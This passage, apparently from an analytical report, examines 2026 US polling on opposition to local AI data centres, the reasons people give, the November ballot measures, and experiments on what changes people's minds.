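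Those statistics also leave out what people gain from free tools. Economists could estimate this gain by asking chatbot users how much they would need to be paid to go without for a month, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with TikTok. However, TikTok users wanted money to give it up alone but would have paid for everyone to be without it. Where people use AI mainly to keep up with others, the payment they ask for would likewise overstate the benefit to society.

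Even a reliable total of the public's gains might not persuade people who think AI mostly benefits the rich. If 100 million users each gained $10 a month, together they would gain $12 billion a year. If 1,000 investors also gained $12 billion a year, the two groups would have equal shares, but each user would gain $120 a year and each investor $12 million.

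## Opposition to data centres and the reasons people give

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed building a data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. When Gallup used parallel wording to ask about a nuclear power plant, 53% were opposed. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked about them in 2001.

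Other polls from 2026 also find more people against a local data centre than for one, but the level of opposition varies. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, puts it at 65%. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* puts it at 67% among registered voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% in the spring and 61% in the summer. The lowest figure in the table below, 46%, comes from *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, and the research firm Public First. The table's last column leaves out people who took neither side.

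| Survey | Date in 2026 | Oppose | Neither or no opinion | Favour | Opposed, among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg | February–March | 49 | 30 | 21 | 70 |
| Gallup | March | 71 | 2 | 27 | 72 |
| Fox News | June | 67 | 1 | 32 | 68 |
| National Security Institute | June | 65 | 18 | 17 | 79 |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61 | 25 | 14 | 81 |
| ITIF | August | 46 | 28 | 26 | 64 |

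Much of the variation depends on whether respondents could avoid taking a side. Gallup and Annenberg asked at about the same time of year, but 30% of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and almost none of Gallup's did. Opposition was 22 points higher in Gallup's survey and support only 6 points higher. If the questions were otherwise alike, people in the middle oppose a local data centre by almost four to one when they have to choose. On AI in general, they seem to lean in favour by nearly two to one.

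Gallup's question also mentioned AI, while Annenberg's, as its release describes it, did not. This difference probably matters less. For *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), Change Research gave voters one of two descriptions in April. One said that data centres power technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they store information and process data. Opposition to building them in the United States was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, a difference that could be chance. 65% opposed building them locally, with hardly any difference between the two descriptions. Many people probably now think of AI when they hear about a data centre.

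Neither explanation accounts for ITIF's low figure, since opposition was lower even among respondents who took a side. Public First's samples or answer options may be responsible, because in another of its polls from about the same time, only 41% opposed a data centre within three miles of their home.

Opposition can also be conditional. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI using data from the pollster Morning Consult, offered voters a middle option between supporting and limiting construction. In the poll, 42% chose the middle option, that data centres bring benefits but need stronger rules to protect residents. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction, 14% wanted them to support it, and 15% weren't sure. ARI adds the first two groups together to report that 71% want "stronger rules or limits", but that figure can combine voters who would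 accept a well-regulated data centre with voters who would accept none.

### How fast opposition grew

As recently as March 2025, most voters supported data centres. The table gives the percentages who were opposed in three surveys by Change Research.

| Where the data centre would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the United States | 14 | 42 | 53 |
| In the voter's local area | 26 | 52 | 65 |
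| Near the voter's home | 40 | 64 | 73–74 |

Over those 13 months, support for a local data centre fell from 51% to about 25%. In every survey, voters liked data centres less the closer they would be built. But opposition to building them locally and opposition to building them anywhere in the country both rose by 39 points, so simply wanting them built somewhere else can't explain the rise. The early answers were also easy to change, because most voters in March 2025 had heard little or nothing about data centres coming to their communities.

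Other pollsters also found opposition rising. In Public First's polling, opposition to a data centre within three miles rose from 28% to 41% in the seven months after January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres outside Washington, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new one in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share has since fallen sharply.

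Growing dislike of AI doesn't seem to have caused the rise in opposition to local data centres, at least in 2026. In Annenberg's surveys, that opposition rose by 12 points, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country didn't rise. Dislike of AI could still have contributed if people who already disliked it learned only this year what data centres were for.

### Reasons for and against

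The harms people see from data centres are mostly to the environment and households, and the benefits they see are mostly economic. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 8,512 adults in January. The first four columns of figures in the table are percentages of all adults, and they don't add up to 100 because Pew didn't ask these questions of the quarter who had heard nothing about data centres. The last column covers only people who had heard a lot.

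| Effect on | Mostly bad | Neither | Not sure | Mostly good | Mostly bad, among those who had heard a lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 39 | 14 | 17 | 4 | 63 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 10 | 21 | 6 | 67 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 17 | 22 | 6 | 51 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 17 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 12 | 27 | 23 | 23 |

Even for jobs and tax revenue, only about a quarter of adults thought data centres had a mostly good effect. Many people had no view, which helps explain why opinion shifted so much in the following months.

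In April Gallup asked people to explain their position on data centres in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were concerned about traffic, population growth or other effects on local life, and a similar share were concerned about economic harm such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opponents objected to AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue, while few mentioned what AI might do for them.

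Concern about utility bills ranks higher when pollsters supply a list of reasons. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% said they would think about higher energy or water prices when considering a local proposal, and 50% about environmental damage. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) describes a survey paid for by OpenAI in which electricity bills also ranked first (23%), ahead of harm from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water (13%). Some of Gallup's respondents who wrote "energy" may also have been thinking of their bills, so the order of the reasons is uncertain.

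Worry about the environment predicts opposition to data centres better than worry about energy does. Gallup found that 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who didn't, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 8 points between people who worried about the cost and availability of energy and those who didn't. Worry about bills may be so common that it no longer separates opponents from supporters. Democrats are more likely both to worry about the environment and to oppose data centres, so party may explain some of the 26-point gap.

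In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed to data centres. Republican and Democratic opponents gave similar reasons, and both groups used the words "water" and "power" most in the National Security Institute's survey.

People also object to how companies and councils make decisions about data centres, which surveys about effects can miss. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres. Of the opponents' arguments, 43% were about scarce resources, and 34% were about secrecy and disputed choices of site. Posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1, but that ratio is probably too high because the researchers counted any post reporting the rejection of a data centre as opposed, even if its writer was only passing on news. The emphasis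 on secrecy fits the OpenAI-funded survey, in which 28% of voters said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

### Are people right about bills, water, jobs and taxes?

Pew found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This fits badly with the view of some people in the industry that opponents don't know enough. Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, told Gioino (2026), in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*, that the backlash came from "a lack of education". But people who have heard a lot haven't necessarily heard the truth, and those who already dislike data centres may follow the subject more closely, so the beliefs themselves need checking.

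The public's worry about electricity has a solid basis. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) report that even a fairly modest 100-megawatt data centre can use as much power as 90,000 homes. They say operators concede the concern about electricity but call the one about water overblown. Gioino puts data centres' share of US electricity at about 4.4%, up from 1.9% in 2018, and says it could reach 12% by 2028.

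Heavy use doesn't automatically mean higher bills for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends *F* a year to supply *Q* units of electricity, and a data centre adds *f* to its costs and *q* to its sales. If all customers pay the same rate, the new price is

(*F* + *f*) / (*Q* + *q*)

This is higher than the old price only if *f*/*q* is greater than *F*/*Q*, meaning that each unit for the data centre costs more to supply than existing units did. For example, suppose a utility spends $100 million to supply 1,000 million kilowatt-hours, at 10 cents each, and a data centre buys 500 million more. If the utility has spare capacity and its costs rise by only $35 million, the price falls to 9 cents. If it has to build power stations and lines and its costs rise by $80 million, the price rises to 12 cents. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would then pay $18 more each month. In a poll reported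 by E&E News, a rise of $10 a month halved support for a local data centre.

Data centres are more likely to raise electricity bills where demand grows faster than supply. The Wilder School (2025) at Virginia Commonwealth University said that unmanaged growth in Virginia would make it difficult to build enough infrastructure, and that the extra demand would likely raise consumers' costs. But regulators can make data centres pay the additional costs, and nearly eight in ten Virginia voters want them to pay extra fees for this purpose, according to Orlando (2026), in *VCU POLL*. Higher fuel prices and repairs to old power lines also raise bills, so rising bills do not prove that data centres are to blame.

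Water is a bigger problem in some places than in the country as a whole. Gioino reports that data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. That is about 50 gallons per American that year, less than a typical person uses at home in a day. Clark and Halsey calculate that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, about as much as seven golf courses. That much might go unnoticed in a wet county but matter a great deal in a desert. In Tucson, Arizona, Amazon dropped a project after residents objected to its cooling system. So a national total doesn't show whether local supplies are at risk, and water is a weaker general objection to data centres than electricity.

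Supporters and opponents of data centres can both be right about jobs, because they may be thinking of different ones. Building a data centre takes many workers, but running it takes far fewer. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier research in which residents accepted that data centres were necessary but thought they offered few jobs for an industrial development. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), opponents surveyed by Gallup gave the limited number of permanent jobs as one of their reasons. Pew asked only about "local jobs", so some respondents may have had construction work in mind and others permanent jobs.

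The effect of a data centre on tax revenue depends partly on the level of government. A county can collect property tax from a data centre while the state gives up sales tax on the equipment inside it. The sales tax exemption in Texas will cost a projected $3.3 billion, according to research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). However, the state loses revenue only on projects that companies would have built in Texas without the exemption, for example because of the land or the power supply.

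### Whether AI users accept data centres

In some surveys, but not all, people who use AI a lot are more willing to have a data centre nearby. The Fox News poll found that 32% of voters favoured one in their area, compared with 54% of those who used AI at least weekly. Fox News doesn't say how many voters used AI at least weekly, but 18% used it daily, so support among voters who didn't use it weekly was at most 27%. Clark and Halsey, whose survey YouGov ran in December 2025, likewise found that moderate and heavy users were about 20% more supportive than others.

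Annenberg found almost no such pattern. In its summer survey, 64% of non-users opposed a local data centre, as did 60% of light users and 60% of heavy users. At most 46% of weekly users in the Fox News poll can have been opposed. Annenberg's middle answer doesn't explain this difference, because offering one would normally reduce the share opposed. The polls also defined heavy use differently, and Fox News interviewed only registered voters, but these differences don't obviously account for a gap of at least 14 points. Annenberg also found that people's AI use in the spring did not predict their opposition in the summer.

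The link between using AI and accepting data centres is therefore less certain than the link between using AI and being optimistic about it. Where the first link exists, it could be because people keen on new technology are more willing both to use chatbots and to welcome data centres. Acceptance has not grown with use. Daily use among voters rose from 11% to 18% in the year to June 2026, according to Fox News, and opposition to data centres rose steeply over much of the same period.

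Liking a chatbot gives people little reason to want a data centre close by. A user in Ohio gets the same answers whether the computers are in Ohio or Iowa, but she puts up with the noise and any higher bills only if they are in Ohio. She could use AI daily, hope that companies build more data centres, and vote against one near her home without contradicting herself.

*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of people who oppose data centres live near one. Most Americans don't live near one, whatever their opinion, so this figure doesn't show that neighbours mind less. Comparing people who live near a data centre with similar people who don't would be more informative.

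Surveys differ on whether younger or older people are more opposed to data centres. In Annenberg's survey, opposition was highest among adults under 30 (70%) and lowest among those 65 and over (57%). The Fox News poll found the reverse, with fewer than six in ten voters under 30 opposed, and Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. These polls have small samples of young people. Pew's survey was several times larger, and found that 54% of adults under 30 thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those 65 and over. On balance, the evidence suggests that young people are at least as critical as older people.

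### Ten kinds of development

People object to many kinds of construction, so opposition to data centres is easier to interpret alongside opposition to other developments. ITIF and Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online in August 2026 about ten kinds of development in their community.

| Development | Oppose | Support | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | 15 | 58 | +43 |
| Road | 18 | 48 | +30 |
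| Solar farm | 22 | 47 | +25 |
| Warehouse | 23 | 44 | +21 |
| Wind farm | 22 | 43 | +21 |
| Railway station | 25 | 43 | +18 |
| Shopping centre | 26 | 42 | +16 |
| Offices | 25 | 35 | +10 |
| Power plant or other electrical infrastructure | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Data centre | 46 | 26 | −20 |

Data centres were the only one of the ten with more opponents than supporters. This result deserves some trust because it runs against the position of ITIF, which wants the country to build more of them. Warehouses are also large, plain buildings but scored 41 points higher, which suggests that a dislike of such buildings doesn't explain the opposition. When the pollsters asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data centre.

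Support also depended on what the data centres were for. When asked about building more in America, 42% of respondents supported data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed them, a net score of +18. ITIF calls the 42% a majority, but it is less than half. Data centres for government records scored +11, and those for training AI models scored −2. Data centres for online banking also need power and cooling, so resource use is probably not people's only objection.

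Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, concludes that opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general. That may be partly right, but the polling doesn't fully support it. Few of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned AI when explaining their view, and Annenberg's respondents turned against data centres without becoming more negative about AI. Perhaps people mind giving up water or power more when it is for something they don't want.

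Support for data centres may also be unusually low in the United States. ITIF says an earlier Public First survey found substantially less support there than in other countries, but ITIF does not give figures or name the countries, so the size of the difference is unclear. Other surveys have found a difference in the same direction in attitudes to AI as a whole.

### Blocked projects and state pauses

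Koyama and colleagues cite an estimate that opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. By October 2026 the total was more than $100 billion, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Clark and Halsey cite a Heatmap News count of 25 projects cancelled in 2025, up from six in 2024.

These totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, and a company that leaves one county may build in the next. Park told Gioino that developers "kind of don't care" about local bans for this reason, although 69 local governments had imposed moratoriums by May. Clark and Halsey think that difficulty connecting to the power grid holds back the largest companies more than public opinion does, because these companies prefer to expand existing sites. Smaller developers looking for new land suffer more from local opposition.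 Clark and Halsey made this assessment in February, before opposition rose further and whole states began to act.

New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium, and Texas halted permits before the November election. But governments haven't always followed public opinion. Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have paused construction until November 2027, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. Augusta Free Press reports that over 70% of Virginia voters oppose sales tax exemptions for data centres, but an attempt to end them in the state budget failed.

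Opponents are also more willing to act than supporters. Verasight found that 40% of adults would consider signing a petition against a local data centre, while fewer than one in ten would do anything to support one. A council that hears only from people who turn up will therefore hear even more opposition than the polls show.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete and 12 partial bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had gone the same way.

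Lundry, an analyst who tracked the results, uses a wider definition and counts 46 of 47. The side in favour of restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes. The table gives that side's average share by type of measure. It omits a measure in Perry, Ohio, that passed with 87% and requires companies seeking a tax break to post a bond.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restrictions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
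| Advisory vote on having data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71 |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51 |

Votes were close only where the ballot didn't mention data centres. The ballot in Harwood, North Dakota, the single exception among the 41, didn't mention them either. About 75% of its 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. They may have disliked the extra procedure without liking data centres, so calling the result a win for the industry overstates it.

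These towns are not a random sample of the country. People are more likely to organise a vote where a project is close and opposition is already strong, and citizens started more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). But national exit polls, which question people who have just voted, found similar opposition. In both the NBC and the CBS poll, 76% opposed a data centre in their community. Lundry reports that the CBS figure was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans. *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published by Rasmussen Reports on 23 November, reports a smaller majority.

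It is less clear how many people chose candidates on this basis. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90% said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. The survey that OpenAI paid for shows how easily question design can inflate such figures. Its pollsters asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Just 3% named data centres as their most important issue.

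CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed them stayed with their party. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They might have won anyway, since Democrats made large gains across the country. The connection is more direct in Piqua, Ohio, where residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

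The elections could affect far more construction than the local measures. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a halt to data centre construction until the state passes laws on the centres' air pollution, their use of water and electricity, and property rights. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

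## What changes people's minds about a data centre

The reasons people give for opposing a data centre don't show what would change their minds. Someone who objects to its water use might accept a data centre that used no water, or might raise another objection. Researchers disagree about what causes the opposition, and their explanations suggest different remedies.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks people judge a data centre like any large industrial project, by weighing its benefits to the area against its drawbacks. Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, puts more emphasis on distrust. It argues that people don't believe the companies and officials who promise benefits, and expect the gains to go to somebody else. Researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute think people are judging the AI industry as a whole. The table shows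 what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What should change people's minds | What should make little difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local costs and benefits | Lower bills, less noise or more permanent jobs | What the computers do |
| Distrust | Money before construction, or a promise with legal force | A bigger promise from the same company |
| Judgement of the AI industry | Rules for AI, or a data centre with another purpose | More money for the town |

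More than one of these can be true, and they overlap. Someone who distrusts a developer will probably also expect higher bills, because they doubt the developer will pay for its own power lines.

### Local costs and benefits

In a November 2025 YouGov survey for Ansolabehere, 1,000 Americans said whether they would support or oppose four kinds of large facility in their area. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), warehouses for online shopping scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centres 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Most respondents expected a data centre to bring both harm and good. While 66% thought it would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs and about as many expected economic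 growth.

People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But the two groups also differed in other beliefs. When Ansolabehere accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the link between expected prices and support shrank by about half. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other belief he measured.

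That result is less informative than it seems. "Quality of life" can cover noise, traffic or just how a place feels, so asking about it is close to asking whether people want the data centre. Someone who objects to AI, or to the company building the data centre, could easily say that life nearby would get worse, and that answer would count as evidence that people care about local effects.

The Salata Institute also concludes that data centres are "not uniquely controversial", but this soon went out of date. By August 2026 they were the only one of ten kinds of development in ITIF's poll with more opponents than supporters. In December 2025, a month after Ansolabehere's survey, Clark and Halsey had already found that more than 60% of voters opposed a local "AI data center". YouGov ran both surveys, so the difference probably comes more from the questions than from the panel.

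Pew's surveys give the local explanation some further support. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that between January and September more Americans came to see data centres as bad for the environment and for energy costs. Over much of the same period, people became less willing to have one nearby. It is unclear which change came first, though, because people who turn against data centres for another reason may become more willing to believe bad things about them.

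In a Politico poll of 2,093 adults in January 2026, 53% of people who said they lived within a mile of a data centre would support a new one nearby, compared with 31% of those 20 or more miles away (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). Fears that a data centre will be unpleasant to live beside may fade with experience. But neighbours are also more likely to live in cities, where people are used to large buildings, and some may work in the industry. Roughly a quarter of respondents didn't know what a data centre was or described it wrongly, so some of the reported distances may be wrong.

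### Distrust

On 2 June 2026, Third Way and the polling firm Impact Research gathered 100 swing voters for an online discussion that combined open questions with votes. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that participants expected data centres to benefit someone, "just not them". One said, "We end up paying for their corporate welfare." Another complained that large companies take tax breaks and then fail to deliver the jobs. Even most supporters saw data centres as a "necessary evil" that would be built somewhere anyway.

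The participants watched Kevin O'Leary, an investor, defend his planned AI data centre campus in Utah to the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson. O'Leary said the project would create 2,000 long-term jobs and 10,000 in construction and manufacturing. Carlson asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah could justify what AI would do to other American workers. Participants, including liberals who said they rarely agreed with Carlson, overwhelmingly sided with him. They also watched Sam Altman of OpenAI tell Congress about the benefits of AI and data centres. Most didn't believe him, and one said he was "selling his own medicine".

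Sagatelova and Becker conclude that the opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. The reaction to Carlson doesn't fit that conclusion well. His argument was about AI taking other people's jobs, so participants who sided with him may have been objecting to AI itself. Clips of two men who stand to make money from AI are also likely to bring out distrust in a group that might otherwise have talked about something else. Third Way says the findings can't be extrapolated to the whole population. It also believes the United States needs more data centres to keep its lead over China. Distrust is a convenient explanation for anyone who wants to build them, because better guarantees might reduce it.

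An earlier Third Way poll suggests how much guarantees might change opinion. It asked about data centres built the "right way", meaning they would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to other customers. On those terms, 43% supported building data centres in their state and 41% were opposed. In the online group, a slight majority was still opposed. Some opponents may not have believed the premise, as the distrust explanation would predict, and others may have cared more about noise, land or AI.

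### The Virginia experiment

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a National Security Institute study in which researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to judge one of four facilities: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill site. About 200 people judged each facility, saying how they would feel about having it within 10 miles of their home.

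The researchers chose facilities that share some features with data centres and lack others. Warehouses remind people of Amazon, a large technology company, but bring more permanent jobs than data centres do. Nuclear plants carry obvious dangers but have no link to big technology companies. Landfill sites take up space, but everyone needs them.

Respondents also wrote down their thoughts and rated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighbourhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Finally, they rated how "opportunistic" its builder was, meaning how willing it would be to break promises, distort facts or harm the community to get ahead.

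People liked warehouses most, followed by nuclear plants, data centres and landfill sites. They expected data centres to benefit the town less than any of the other three, but to benefit the country nearly as much as nuclear plants. Data centres were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. Respondents rated data centre developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse developers the least.

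A third of the people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favourably. Only 15% of those who judged a data centre, about 30 people, mentioned jobs unprompted, and about six of them were sceptical. The gap in mentions of jobs is much too large to be chance. Cole doesn't give the size of most of the other differences, and with 200 people per group, a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be chance.

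The institute says people who evaluate a data centre "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Its researcher Maura Austin was more cautious, telling Kutner (2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*), "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

The experiment can't establish this. Random assignment shows that people react differently to a data centre and a warehouse, but the two differ in jobs, electricity, water and familiarity as well as in their link to AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have had to describe the same building with different uses. Their results fit the local explanation at least as well, since people's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on what they expected it to do for their town. Local benefits can't fully explain the results either, because people expected more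 of them from a landfill site than from a data centre and still liked the landfill less.

The ratings of builders fit the distrust explanation. Cole suggests that people think data centre developers are opportunistic because they bring few local benefits, but people might equally expect few benefits because they already distrust the developers. The institute has an interest in the subject, since it holds that American security will depend on data centres and treats public opposition as an obstacle to building them.

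### Is it really about AI?

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, while general views of AI stayed stable. If the rise reflected people's judgement of the AI industry, their views of AI should have worsened too.

Many opponents of a local data centre also don't expect AI to harm the country. In the summer, 61% of adults opposed a local data centre but only 39% expected AI to harm the country, so at least 22% opposed the data centre without expecting that harm. Among heavy AI users, the figures were 60% and 29%, so that share was at least 31%.

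Attitudes to AI could still explain the rise in opposition if people who had always disliked AI only connected it with data centres this year. But that group is about 40% of adults, so if nobody else changed their mind, opposition within it would have had to rise by 30 points in four months to produce the 12-point national increase (12 ÷ 0.4). A more plausible version of this explanation is that people worry about particular effects of AI, such as lost jobs, while expecting its overall effect to be mixed. Heavy users fit this description, since they are as likely as anyone to expect harm to employment.

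In a wording test by Change Research, about 65% of people opposed a local data centre whether or not the description mentioned AI. A few weeks later, RMG Research found much less opposition in a poll published by Napolitan News Service. It told 1,000 voters that data centres power the high-speed internet used for remote work, education, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, and 49% favoured one in their community while 40% opposed it. RMG's description didn't mention AI, but neither did one of Change Research's, so leaving AI out can't explain the difference. Reminding people of services they like may have had more effect.

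The purpose of a data centre does seem to matter. Respondents to ITIF's poll were much keener on data centres for banking and streaming than on ones for training AI. Offices for an AI lab also did poorly, although an office needs little water or power.

Politics may explain some of what looks like a judgement on AI. When Politico asked in January about a plan to build more data centres in the US, 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris were in favour. When the question described a push by Donald Trump to build data centres to develop AI models, 28% were. Among undecided voters, support was 36% with the first wording and 15% with the second. The second wording added both Trump and AI, so the comparison doesn't show which lowered support. But the Washington Examiner reports that between January and July, opposition to a data centre within three miles rose by 20 points among Harris voters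 and by only 7 or 8 among Trump voters. A general dislike of AI doesn't obviously explain so large a difference.

Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, reached a conclusion similar to Virginia's. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that the firm attributes opposition less to living close by than to "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness". Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) explains that the firm surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels in May and deliberately over-represented five states with current projects. Milltown advises companies on their reputations, so it stands to gain if they see opposition as a reputation problem.

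Local drawbacks and benefits probably explain more of the rise in opposition during 2026 than attitudes to AI do. Dislike of AI may still make people less willing to put up with those drawbacks.

### The price of support

If people object to a data centre because they would bear the local burdens while others benefit, money might change their minds. In June 2026 the National Security Institute surveyed about 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 opposed a local data centre or had no opinion. It asked these non-supporters to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and to state how large the rebate would have to be before they would be willing to say they supported construction.

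The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. The institute scaled the median up to $240 million for a median-sized county, which implies about 24,000 residents. But paying each resident $10,000 would win over only about half the non-supporters. The table converts the answers into shares of all residents, assuming the county resembles the sample.

| Residents | Percentage |
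| --- | --- |
| Support a data centre without payment | 17 |
| Would support it for $10,000 or less | 41 |
| Want more than $10,000, up to $1 million | 23 |
| Would accept only more than $1 million | 18 |

A payment of $10,000 would raise support from about 17% to 59%. Most of the $240 million would not increase support, because 17% would go to residents who already support the data centre and 41% to residents whom the payment wouldn't persuade.

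A bare majority would be cheaper. *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis of what appear to be early responses to the same survey, counts existing supporters as people who would accept $0. On that basis, half of all respondents would have backed a data centre for $5,000 or less. In the same county this would cost $120 million. Either sum would be a heavy burden on a $1 billion data centre, like the one Meta planned in Piqua, but $240 million is only 2.4% of a $10 billion campus.

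The institute's headline figure also probably understates how much money it would take to persuade opponents. About a fifth of its non-supporters had no opinion, and most of them would presumably accept less than people who were firmly against the idea. If $10,000 won over everyone without an opinion, it would need to win over only 36% of opponents to reach half of all non-supporters, so the median opponent would want more than $10,000.

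Richer non-supporters asked for more. The median was $10,000 for those with household incomes under $75,000, $25,000 for those with $75,000 to $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that. A developer who offered everyone the same amount would win support most easily in poor places. That might suit the residents, who need the money, but it would also put more of the noise and pollution in the towns least able to turn the money down.

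Hypothetical prices can mislead in either direction. Nobody loses anything by asking for too much, and a question about a negotiation encourages people to start high. A rise of $25 a month in electricity bills would take 33 years to cost a household $10,000, so either people expect much worse than higher bills or many were bargaining. Some people named a huge sum as a way of refusing. In the unsigned analysis, one person entered a 1 followed by 308 zeros, and 141 people asked for more than $1 billion. Such answers make the average useless but barely affect the median.

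On the other hand, people who tell a pollster that $5,000 would be enough may feel differently once the generators are running. Unlike the students in the TikTok study, the Virginia respondents had no reason to think that anyone would act on their answers. They also only had to imagine being "willing to say" that they supported the project, which is a smaller commitment than voting for it.

Developers can offer things other than cash. The institute has run another experiment to find out where people would prefer the money to go. It randomly assigned respondents to one of four conditions and questioned them before and after. This design is better than asking for a price because it shows whether each person's view changed and whether it changed more under one condition than another. The institute's October overview, the *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, doesn't report which investment people preferred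 or how much any of the investments changed support.

### Bills, safety rules and facts

Pollsters have tried several other ways to move opinion. Some compared random groups, while others asked people what had changed their minds, which is much weaker evidence. The table lists the main tests and the interests behind them.

| Test | What the result rests on | Sponsor's interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
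| Four facilities, National Security Institute | Random groups | Sees data centres as vital to national security |
| Higher bills, Politico | Supporters' answers to imagined price rises | News outlet with no evident stake |
| AI safety rules, AI Policy Institute | Choices between hypothetical options | Promotes the regulation of AI |
| Facts and benefits, Rainey Center | People's own reports of being moved | Advises on how to win support for construction |

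Higher bills quickly reduce support. When Politico's pollster, Public First, asked people who were open to a local data centre about an extra $10 a month on their energy bills, support halved. At $25, 39% of them would still support it and 48% would oppose it. At $50, almost 60% were opposed. These results fit the local explanation, but they only show how data centres can lose supporters. Opponents who dislike data centres for other reasons might still oppose them if bills stayed the same. The question also made people think about a cost they might not have expected.

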